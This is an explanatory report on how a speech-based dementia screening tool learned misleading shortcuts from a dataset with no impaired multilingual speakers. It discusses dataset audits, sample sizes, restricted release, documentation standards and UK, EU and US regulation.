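The COVID-19 team could expose the false signal because its dataset included infected and uninfected people with the same symptoms. The Sheffield team can't run the equivalent check because it has no impaired multilingual speakers to match with the healthy ones. Its recruitment has a similar weakness, since every multilingual speaker came through a community centre and every impaired participant came by another route. Budd and colleagues include the recruitment of positive and negative cases through different channels among the flaws that keep studies from meeting standards for reporting diagnostic tests.

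### Background noise and borrowed X-rays

A classifier can also detect a diagnosis from the sound of the recording room, as the one trained on silences from the Pittsburgh dementia recordings did. Liu and colleagues also measured how much this had inflated accuracy on the full recordings, which was 97% on the original files and 82% on the cleaned ones. The same cleaning barely changed the results on a Mandarin dataset (81.0% before, 80.7% after), so it had probably not removed useful speech.

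Background noise in the Sheffield and Bradford centres poses a similar risk. If a classifier learned to associate that noise with health, it might classify a woman with dementia as healthy because she took the test at her community centre. The average ratio of speech to background noise differed by less than 2.5 decibels between groups, so the noise level alone is unlikely to distinguish them, but the kind of noise could still differ. The team could check by training a classifier to tell the centre recordings from the others using only the pauses.

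Adding data from a new source can make a model less accurate for some patients, even when some of the test patients come from that source. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to find disease in chest X-rays from one hospital dataset, then retrained them with a second dataset added. They tested each model on healthy and diseased patients from each source, and recorded its lowest accuracy among these four groups. Adding the second dataset reduced this lowest accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%).

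Compton and colleagues attribute the harm to differences in how common a disease was at each source. If one hospital has many more cases, a model can score well by identifying the hospital and predicting the disease more often there. In 37 of the 47 harmful comparisons, accuracy rose for the patients this shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the rest. The models could easily identify the source, since a patch of eight by eight pixels was enough to distinguish two pairs of datasets with 99.6% accuracy.

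For most diseases, the rarer the disease was in the added dataset relative to the original, the more harm the added data did. The Sheffield community centres are an extreme case, because nobody recorded there was impaired. Pneumonia was harder to detect than an enlarged heart, and the added data harmed its detection more. Compton and colleagues suggest that models may rely more on hospital-specific clues when the real signs are hard to find. If so, the risk for CognoMemory may be greater for MCI than for dementia.

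### Searching a dataset for shortcuts before training

Researchers found most of these shortcuts only after building models. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a newer method that looks for them in the data. Johns Hopkins University developed it with the FDA. It extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier method for medical images, to text and tables. The work has since appeared in npj Digital Medicine, according to ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

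G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute, such as age or clinic, two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis. Detectability measures how well a model can work out the attribute from the scan, text or recording. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut, because a model can detect it in the data and use it to predict the diagnosis.

In 25,331 images of skin lesions, the attributes with the highest combined scores were the year and the height and width of the image, ahead of age, sex and skin colour. Image size has nothing to do with cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic produced the picture. Drenkow and colleagues also inserted an artificial clue into the images to estimate the worst-case effect of a model relying on a shortcut as informative as these, and the AUC fell by about 0.2. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases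 in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a skin cancer model that produced 40% more false positives on images where clinicians had marked the skin.

The audit could be misleading if applied to CognoMemory. Across all 1,395 participants, knowing whether someone is multilingual removes only about 6% of the uncertainty about whether they are impaired. That figure is an average over a dataset in which multilingual speakers are a small minority. For each of the 202 multilingual speakers, this knowledge removes all the uncertainty. Small groups can also disappear from an audit. Drenkow and colleagues merged or dropped categories with fewer than 100 people where necessary in their intensive care data, and the 54 Somali speakers in the Sheffield study would fall below that threshold.

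The method covers only recorded attributes, so a team that never noted where each test took place could not audit the effect of the room. It also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a real symptom. For example, long pauses would score high on both measures, and only someone who knows about dementia could say that they belong in the model. An audit can reveal a one-sided group, but it does not estimate how many cases the tool would miss there.

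### How many impaired speakers would be enough

The number of impaired people a team needs depends on how precisely it wants to know the tool's sensitivity. The standard formula is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01, or about 62 people. A margin of 5 points requires about 246 people.

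| Margin of error | Impaired people needed per group | People to test if 10% are impaired | People to test if 40% are impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points either way | 62 | 620 | 155 |
| 5 points either way | 246 | 2,460 | 615 |

The 10% column might describe older people tested in the community, and the 40% column might describe people seen at a memory clinic. The totals for all four Sheffield and Bradford groups together are four times as large. A team that wants separate figures for MCI and dementia needs 62 people with MCI and 62 with dementia in every group.

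Comparing groups can take even more people. A team would need about 80 impaired people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 80% in monolingual speakers to 60% in Somali speakers. If the drop were only to 70%, the team would need about 290 in each.

A small team can learn something useful from even ten impaired Somali speakers. If a model had learned to call everyone with a Somali accent healthy, it would miss all ten. Catching none of ten would rule out a true sensitivity above about 31%, and that would be reason enough not to use the tool for that group. A team should run this check as soon as it has ten speakers, without waiting for the other 52.

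Everyone tested also needs an independent diagnosis, including the people the tool clears. Suppose a team tests 620 Somali speakers, of whom 62 are impaired. The tool flags 50 of the 62, along with 185 healthy people. If the clinic assesses only the 235 people flagged, it will find the 50 but not the 12 the tool missed, so sensitivity will appear to be 100%. Assessing a random sample of the people cleared would cost less than assessing all of them, but the sample would have to be large because only 12 of the 385 are impaired.

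### Comparing the remedies

Only recruiting impaired speakers can supply the missing information, and memory clinics with interpreters are the most efficient place to recruit them. Suppose a clinic sees 20 Somali-speaking patients a year, eight of whom are impaired, and half of those eight agree to take part and can complete the test. Eight such clinics, each supplying four people a year, would need about two years to reach 62. A network of clinics in several cities could recruit this many, but one city probably could not.

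If impaired people were recruited only from clinics and healthy people still came only from community centres, the model could learn a new shortcut and tell them apart by the room or the microphone. The COVID-19 classifiers benefited in a similar way from how people had joined. The clinics should therefore also record patients whose assessments find no impairment, and perhaps the relatives who come with them. Champions could record impaired people at home or at the centres, using the same equipment.

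Pooling similar groups reduces the number of people needed, because 62 impaired speakers could come from the Somali, Chinese and South Asian communities combined. The similar false positive rates in the four groups offer some support for pooling, but groups with the same false positive rate can differ in sensitivity. If each group had 16 impaired people, and the tool caught 15 in each of three groups but only five among the Somali speakers, pooled sensitivity would be 50 out of 64, or 78%. That looks acceptable, but the tool would have missed 11 of the 16 Somali patients.

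As a compromise, statisticians often give each group its own estimate but pull the estimates of small groups towards the average. This works reasonably well for a group with ten cases. For a group with none, the estimate is just the average of the other groups with a wider margin of error, and its usefulness depends on whether the groups are alike.

Matching exposed the problem in the COVID-19 data, but a team can compare impaired and healthy Somali speakers of the same age and schooling only once it has recruited both. Matching after recruitment also wastes data. The COVID-19 team's matched test set had only 1,814 people from a dataset of 67,842. Coppock and colleagues recommend planning for matching at the start. For a dementia dataset, that could mean looking for a healthy Somali speaker of similar age and schooling each time an impaired one joins.

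Reweighting makes some recordings count more during training, usually those from underrepresented groups. If a dataset had five impaired Somali speakers, a developer could count each of them ten times. With none, there are no recordings of impaired Somali speakers to reweight. Changing the weight of the healthy Somali speakers doesn't help either. In the regression example, counting each of them as a tenth of a person would divide the log-likelihoods in the table by ten, but the fit would still improve as c fell toward minus infinity. Only a weight of zero would stop c from falling, and that would amount to removing the group.

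Discarding recordings until each source has the same share of impaired people runs into the same problem. Compton and colleagues found that this kind of balancing improved the worst group's accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a hospital had done harm, though only 33 of those models then beat the one trained on a single hospital. But discarding healthy Somali speakers can't raise their share of impaired people from zero to the 21% in the original Sheffield training set, so the team would end up deleting all of them.

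Newer methods for choosing data have a similar limit. Gulamali et al. (2025) developed AEquity, which uses learning curves to guide which data to collect or relabel, according to TechTarget's *New AI method mitigates bias in health datasets*. A learning curve shows how a model improves as its training data grows. That could help a team decide whether its next 50 recordings should come from Somali or Cantonese speakers, but the team can't plot a curve for detecting dementia in Somali speakers until someone has recorded a few Somali speakers with dementia.

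A developer could also force the model to ignore accent, which in the regression example means fixing c at 0. This prevents the shortcut, but the 40 false alarms return, and the model then treats pauses the same way in every speaker. Artificial recordings of impaired Somali speakers would also depend on an assumption about how dementia changes their English. Either approach may produce a better model, but the team would still need real patients to test this.

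Until those patients are available, the tool can abstain, giving no result for groups in which nobody has measured its sensitivity. Patients in those groups would go straight to a clinician. This spares them false reassurance, but they lose any speed or convenience the tool offers, and these groups already tend to be diagnosed late. Staff should ask people which languages they speak instead of letting software guess from an accent, and the screen must never show "no result" in a way that someone could read as "healthy".

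A clinic can abstain from using the tool's results and still collect the evidence it lacks. With the patient's consent, staff would record the speech test during an ordinary memory clinic visit and hide the tool's output from everyone involved in the patient's care, so that it could not influence treatment. After the clinician had made a diagnosis, researchers would compare it with the tool's output. Each impaired Somali speaker who agreed would bring the team closer to its target of 62.

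## Stating whom the tool is fit for

Once a team knows its tool's error rates, and which ones it could not measure, it must decide who may use the tool. The team can release the tool for everyone, release it only for the groups whose error rates it has measured, or hold it back until it has tested more people.

Suppose a memory service receives referrals for 900 people who speak only English and 100 multilingual people, and 40% of each group are impaired. The table uses the false positive rates from the Sheffield study (13% for monolingual and 33% for multilingual speakers) and assumes a sensitivity of 80% for monolingual speakers. Nobody has measured sensitivity for multilingual speakers, so the tool could miss none, some or all of the 40 who are impaired.

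| Decision | People tested | Healthy people wrongly flagged | Impaired people missed by the tool | Sent straight to a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release for everyone | 1,000 | 91 | 72, plus 0 to 40 | 0 |
| Release for monolingual speakers only | 900 | 71 | 72 | 100 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Everyone the tool flags still sees a clinician, so it saves an appointment only when it clears someone. Among the 100 multilingual patients, it would correctly clear 40 healthy people. Anyone else it cleared would be an impaired patient it had missed. The gain is small and the risk is unknown, so restricted release looks better than general release.

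Holding the tool back is worse than restricting its release, which would save about 540 appointments. Multilingual patients would see a clinician under either policy. The 72 missed monolingual patients are a reason for caution, but they bear on whether the tool is good enough for anyone.

### What the October 2026 study improved

The Sheffield team's latest results make restricted release more tempting. Pahar and colleagues trained language models on 138 hours of speech from 720 people. Most had reported their own diagnoses, and 140 had no confirmed diagnosis, so the team relabelled them from test scores.

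All 720 participants took eight online tests of attention, executive function (planning and mental control) and memory. In the version that worked best, the team used the average and standard deviation of the healthy volunteers' memory scores to set cutoffs. It labelled anyone at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average "dementia" and anyone between 1.5 and 2.5 below "MCI". If a participant had a MoCA score, the team used that as well, counting 17 or less as dementia, 18 to 25 as MCI and 26 or more as healthy.

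The team then tested the models on 150 other people whom clinicians had diagnosed, 73 of them impaired and 77 healthy. It scored them with F1, in which precision means the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

The team averaged the F1 for impaired people and the F1 for healthy people. With the new labels, this score rose from 0.72 to 0.83 across all 14 prompts combined. The larger rise described earlier, from 0.70, was on the prompt that gained most. Different mixtures of errors can give the same F1, but as an example, a model that missed 22 impaired people and wrongly flagged 23 healthy ones would score about 0.70, while one that missed 13 and wrongly flagged 12 would score about 0.83.

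The gain is probably real but somewhat overstated. The team compared nine ways of relabelling on the same 150 people and reported the best, which favours whichever method happened to suit those people. The same method raised F1 by 0.04 to 0.09 on three other collections of recordings, one of which, *PROCESS-2*, came from the same platform. The people with dementia in the test were also about nine years older on average than the healthy people, so the models may have picked up some signs of age.

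The team left multilingual participants out of the 720 and acknowledges that its findings apply mainly to monolingual English speakers.

### An honest limit or a widening gap

This exclusion was arguably good scientific practice. The team had evidence that its tool misjudged multilingual speakers, had no impaired multilingual speakers to train it on, and said so. Including the healthy multilingual volunteers might have trained the models to treat a Somali accent as a sign of health. Ignoring the problem and advertising an F1 of 0.83 for everybody would have done far more harm.

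One can also read it as the start of a familiar pattern, in which the majority gets a better tool while everyone else waits. Suppose relabelling halves the false positive rate for monolingual speakers, from 13% to about 6.6%, and leaves it at 33% for multilingual speakers. The rate for multilingual speakers would go from two and a half times the monolingual rate to five times, even though the tool had become no less accurate for anyone. If clinics restrict the tool to monolingual speakers, the groups will instead have unequal access, with monolingual patients taking a test at home this week while multilingual patients wait for an appointment.

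Withholding a better test from monolingual patients would not make the tool fairer to a Somali patient. It might slow her care, since she would compete with them for the same appointments. This argument for restricted release assumes that the restriction is temporary. A company that can already sell to most of the market has little commercial reason to pay for two years of recruitment in eight memory clinics. Once clinics have bought the tool, a funder may also consider the problem solved.

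The exclusion is therefore defensible in a research paper, but in a product only if the developer has a plan to end it. The plan could state how many impaired multilingual speakers the developer will recruit and by when, and what happens if it misses that target. A licence that expired if the developer missed the target would give it a reason to recruit them.

### Why the new labels would travel badly

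The developer could not close the gap just by running the October method on multilingual volunteers, because the method defines impairment by comparison with healthy monolingual speakers. Those speakers had an average memory score of about 110. The published cut-off for dementia is about 77, which implies a standard deviation of about 13 and a cut-off for MCI of about 90.

Suppose healthy Somali speakers average 97 on the same tests, one standard deviation below healthy monolingual speakers, because they read the instructions in a second language and have less practice with online tests. If scores follow a bell curve, about 31% of the Somali speakers would fall below the MCI cut-off, compared with 7% of the monolingual speakers. About 7% would receive the label "dementia", compared with fewer than 1%. Models trained on these labels would learn the same error.

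When 200 healthy volunteers from the four Yorkshire centres took the MoCA, 95 scored below 26. Under the MoCA rule, the October method would have wrongly labelled all 95 as having MCI or dementia.

Norms can fail even without a change of language. Pahar and colleagues also tried cut-offs from another study, FLAME, which measured the same three abilities. FLAME's cut-offs for attention and executive function lowered the models' F1 by 0.08 to 0.12 on the three outside collections, while its memory cut-offs lowered F1 much less. The team warns that its own thresholds may reflect the schooling and culture of the people it recruited, and plans to add RUDAS, the ACE-III and the MCE.

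### What a restricted label does in a clinic

Manufacturers of medical devices must state an intended purpose, which describes what the device does and for whom. They can easily write "for adults who speak only English", but reception staff would find that restriction hard to apply.

Staff first need a question that sorts people correctly. "Do you speak English?" would admit all 202 multilingual volunteers. Asking whether someone speaks another language would flag a retired French teacher and a Welsh speaker. The Sheffield studies hardly covered such people, because they used "multilingual" to mean people from ethnic minority communities. A receptionist who judged by surname instead would turn away a British Pakistani man who speaks only English, which would be racial discrimination.

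It would work better to ask people which languages they spoke before they started school and which they speak at home now. Anyone who names a language other than English would go to a clinician. This sends some people there unnecessarily, including the Welsh speaker, but an unnecessary appointment does less harm than a missed dementia diagnosis. The GP could record the answers in the referral letter. The software should ask again before the first prompt, because many people take the test at home without staff present.

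The label should also name what people the tool is not fit for will receive instead. For a Somali speaker, that could be an interview with an interpreter, the MCE and a conversation with a relative. This alternative has to be about as quick as the AI route. If monolingual patients get an answer in two weeks and multilingual patients wait five months, the clinic has followed the label but still made its service less equal. Managers can check for this by comparing the two waiting times every quarter.

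In England, local NHS trusts make their own decisions about AI tools and should ensure that access is equitable, health minister Zubir Ahmed told Parliament in January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He added that the government had not centrally assessed how the growing use of AI affects equality. A trust that buys a restricted tool would therefore have to assess the tool's effect on equality itself.

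Staff may ignore the limit because the AI route is quicker, the clinic is full, or a nurse thinks it insulting to refuse the tool to a woman whose English is perfect. But fluency is poor protection, since most of the South Asian volunteers in Sheffield were fluent and the tool still flagged about a third of them. A program that refuses to start is more reliable than a warning in a manual, provided staff can override it by typing a reason. If they override it often, managers will know that either the question sorts people badly or the alternative route is too slow.

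A result can also stay in a patient's record without the warning that came with it. If a GP's record contains only the words "AI speech test normal", the next doctor will not know that nobody had tested the tool on people like this patient. The result letter should state the group in which the developer measured the tool's errors.

### What the documentation should contain

A clinic can apply a limit on a tool's use only if the developer has written it down, and a developer who uses someone else's dataset depends on the people who built it for the information. Three sets of guidelines cover this, each suited to different readers.

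The STANDING Together recommendations, from Alderman and colleagues, are for people who build or use health datasets. Eighteen cover documentation, which should include a plain-language summary, the reasons for creating the dataset, the origin of the data and what participants were told about its use. It should also include a summary of which groups are present and which are missing, as HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025) describes. Another 11 are for people who use the data, who should identify in advance the groups at risk of worse performance. An earlier version, STANDING Together's *Recommendations for Diversity, Inclusivity, and Generalisability in Artificial Intelligence Health Technologies*, lists the languages people speak among the characteristics that may matter. Language plainly matters for a speech tool, so a table of ages,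 sexes and ethnicities would not be enough.

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers that report a clinical prediction model. Authors who follow it describe who was eligible, known health inequalities in the intended population, what they did about fairness, and the model's performance in key subgroups. PROBAST+AI, from 2025, is a tool for judging such papers. Readers use it to examine the participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis, and to assess the study's risk of bias and its applicability to their own patients.

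The October study applies fairly well, apart from the age differences, to a clinic in a town where nearly everyone speaks only English, but it does not apply at all to a clinic in Bradford that wants to test Punjabi speakers. A single applicability rating for the paper would therefore mislead one of these clinics.

None of the three sets a minimum number of people per group, so a developer can follow all of them and still publish a tool whose sensitivity is unknown in four communities. Documentation lets a buyer see this gap, but someone still has to act on it.

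Counts are more useful than descriptions. Pahar and colleagues write that about 80% of their impaired participants came through clinics, but by their own figures the share was 27 of 115 (23%) in the training set and only 53% with the test set included. The difference affects how far to trust the original diagnoses, and readers can spot it only because the paper also reports the numbers.

### A model statement for the Sheffield dataset

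A developer could attach the statement below to the 1,395 recordings from the study of false alarms. The figures come from the study team, but the wording is invented.

| Group | Languages | Healthy | MCI | Dementia | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | English | 987 | 150 | 56 | 13% | 80% on one task, in a separate test of 40 impaired people |
| Somali, Sheffield | Somali, English | 54 | 0 | 0 | 37% | Unknown |
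| Chinese, Sheffield | Mandarin, Cantonese, English | 47 | 0 | 0 | 28% | Unknown |
| South Asian, Sheffield | Hindi, Urdu, Punjabi, Mirpuri, Arabic, English | 50 | 0 | 0 | 35% | Unknown |
| South Asian, Bradford | Hindi, Urdu, Punjabi, Mirpuri, Arabic, English | 51 | 0 | 0 | 31% | Unknown |
| Speakers of any other language | None recorded | 0 | 0 | 0 | Unknown | Unknown |

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
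| Purpose | Research on whether recorded speech can help clinicians find MCI and dementia |
| Suitable for | Studies of adults in Britain who speak only English, with a clinician making every diagnosis |
| Not suitable for | Clearing or flagging anyone who speaks another language, until a study has measured missed cases in that person's group |
| Who is missing | Multilingual people with MCI or dementia |
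| Why they are missing | The test required English, the centres' rules barred people with a diagnosed neurodegenerative condition, and the centres may have had no patients. The team has not established which reason mattered most |
| Other exclusions | People with severe active mental illness, people too ill for long-term follow-up, and people who could not consent for themselves |
| Source of diagnoses | Clinicians diagnosed NHS patients. Most online volunteers reported their own diagnosis. The team treated everyone from the community centres as healthy |
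| Age | People with dementia averaged 71 years. The averages at the four centres ranged from 41 to 56 |
| Recording conditions | Some recordings from the centres contain background noise or a helper's voice |
| Next review | A fixed date, with the number of impaired multilingual speakers recruited since the last one |

The zero counts matter most. The statement "the dataset includes 202 participants from ethnic minority communities" would be true, but it would reassure buyers who ought to worry. Counting healthy and impaired people in separate columns prevents this false reassurance.

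Few patients will read two tables, so the test should include a shorter statement: "We have checked this test only with people who speak no language except English. If you speak another language, please ask us for an appointment instead." Staff should offer this statement in the main local languages, because the people it concerns are the most likely to misread it in English.

### What the law requires in Europe

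Article 10 of the EU's AI Act legally requires the data behind a high-risk AI system to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must check the data for biases and gaps. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval before sale, as most diagnostic software does. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. They would apply to a British developer only if it supplied its tool in the EU or people there used the results.

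The article measures representativeness against the intended purpose, which gives developers an incentive to narrow the label instead of recruiting more people. A tool intended for all older adults in Bradford needs data on Punjabi speakers, but its developer could meet the requirement without them by labelling it "for adults who speak only English". A regulator might object that such a label discriminates against ethnic minorities, but nobody has yet tested that argument on a medical device. The Act also requires instructions for users to give the system's performance for specific groups where appropriate, so the narrow label would at least be visible.

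### What Britain has promised

Britain has no equivalent of Article 10. Its medical device regulations and equality law bind developers and hospitals, but the 2026 documents on AI and fairness are only advisory.

The most important comes from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body set up by the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA. Its September 2026 report makes health equity a critical part of a device's safety and performance, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Under that principle, a 33% false positive rate in one community would be a safety problem, where a developer might otherwise treat it as a minor fairness issue. The principle's effect will depend on whether the MHRA sets figures, such as a minimum number of impaired people per group. Neither HTN's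 account nor the regulator's announcement gives any.

Two of the Commission's other ideas suit a tool like CognoMemory. The first is staged authorisation, in which a new model works under close supervision until it qualifies for fuller approval. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to a learner driver's L-plates. A speech test could be authorised first for monolingual patients, then for Somali speakers once a study had measured how many of their cases it missed. The second idea is monitoring throughout a device's life, which could catch clinics that use the device on people its label doesn't cover.

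The Commission also found that many AI products are in Class I, the lowest risk class, because their makers declared them to be. A company that did this with a dementia test could set its own limit on whom the test is fit for, with little outside scrutiny. The Commission wants contracts to state which risk controls the manufacturer is responsible for and which the hospital is, so that frontline staff do not bear all the liability. For example, each side may assume the other is running the language check.

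Members of the public reached a similar view in workshops that the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, held with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. One of the five principles that emerged was that AI should not result in worse care for any group. Restricted release is consistent with this principle if multilingual patients are seen as promptly as before, but not if their clinic loses staff because the AI handles most referrals.

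The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) confirms that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. This promise does not by itself change developers' legal duties. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA will issue draft guidance by December 2026 on how to manage changes to AI devices after release, and will consult in 2027 on how to classify them. Adding a language group to a tool's label is one such change, so a slow procedure would give developers another reason to leave the label narrow.

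The NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent body that studies ethnic inequalities in health, published *Towards Trustworthy, Equitable AI in the NHS* in the same week as the Commission's report. According to *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (NHS Race and Health Observatory, 2026), the paper followed a round table in July and stresses involving diverse communities early. *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body* (Bone, 2026) presents the paper as a call for compulsory standards, which the Observatory cannot impose. The emphasis on early involvement fits the Sheffield experience, where the team learned about background noise, taboos and missing older members only by working in the centres.

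### What remains in the United States

*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) advises hospital leaders on what to do as federal requirements narrow. One of these requirements, from a 2024 rule, was that suppliers of certified health record software give users details of their predictive tools, including the intended patients, the groups for whom users should avoid the tool, and how well the training data represented patients. This came closer than most rules to demanding a statement like the one above, but in December 2025 the US health department proposed removing it.

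Other American protections are more general. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits health providers that receive federal money from discriminating by race or national origin. A 2024 regulation applied this to decision tools, requiring providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that makers of AI devices report performance by subgroup, but such guidance is not binding.

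With weaker federal rules, hospitals' purchasing contracts matter more. Runquist supplies model contract clauses, an equity checklist to complete before buying, and a lighter version for small hospitals. Runquist concedes that there is more evidence on bias against Black patients than on bias against other groups, and a Somali speaker's risk may come from her language as much as her race. A hospital could therefore add a clause requiring the supplier to state, for each language group the hospital serves, how many impaired people the supplier tested and how many the tool missed. If the supplier tested no impaired Somali speakers, the hospital can refuse to use the tool for Somali speakers and make part of the price depend on the supplier doing that testing.
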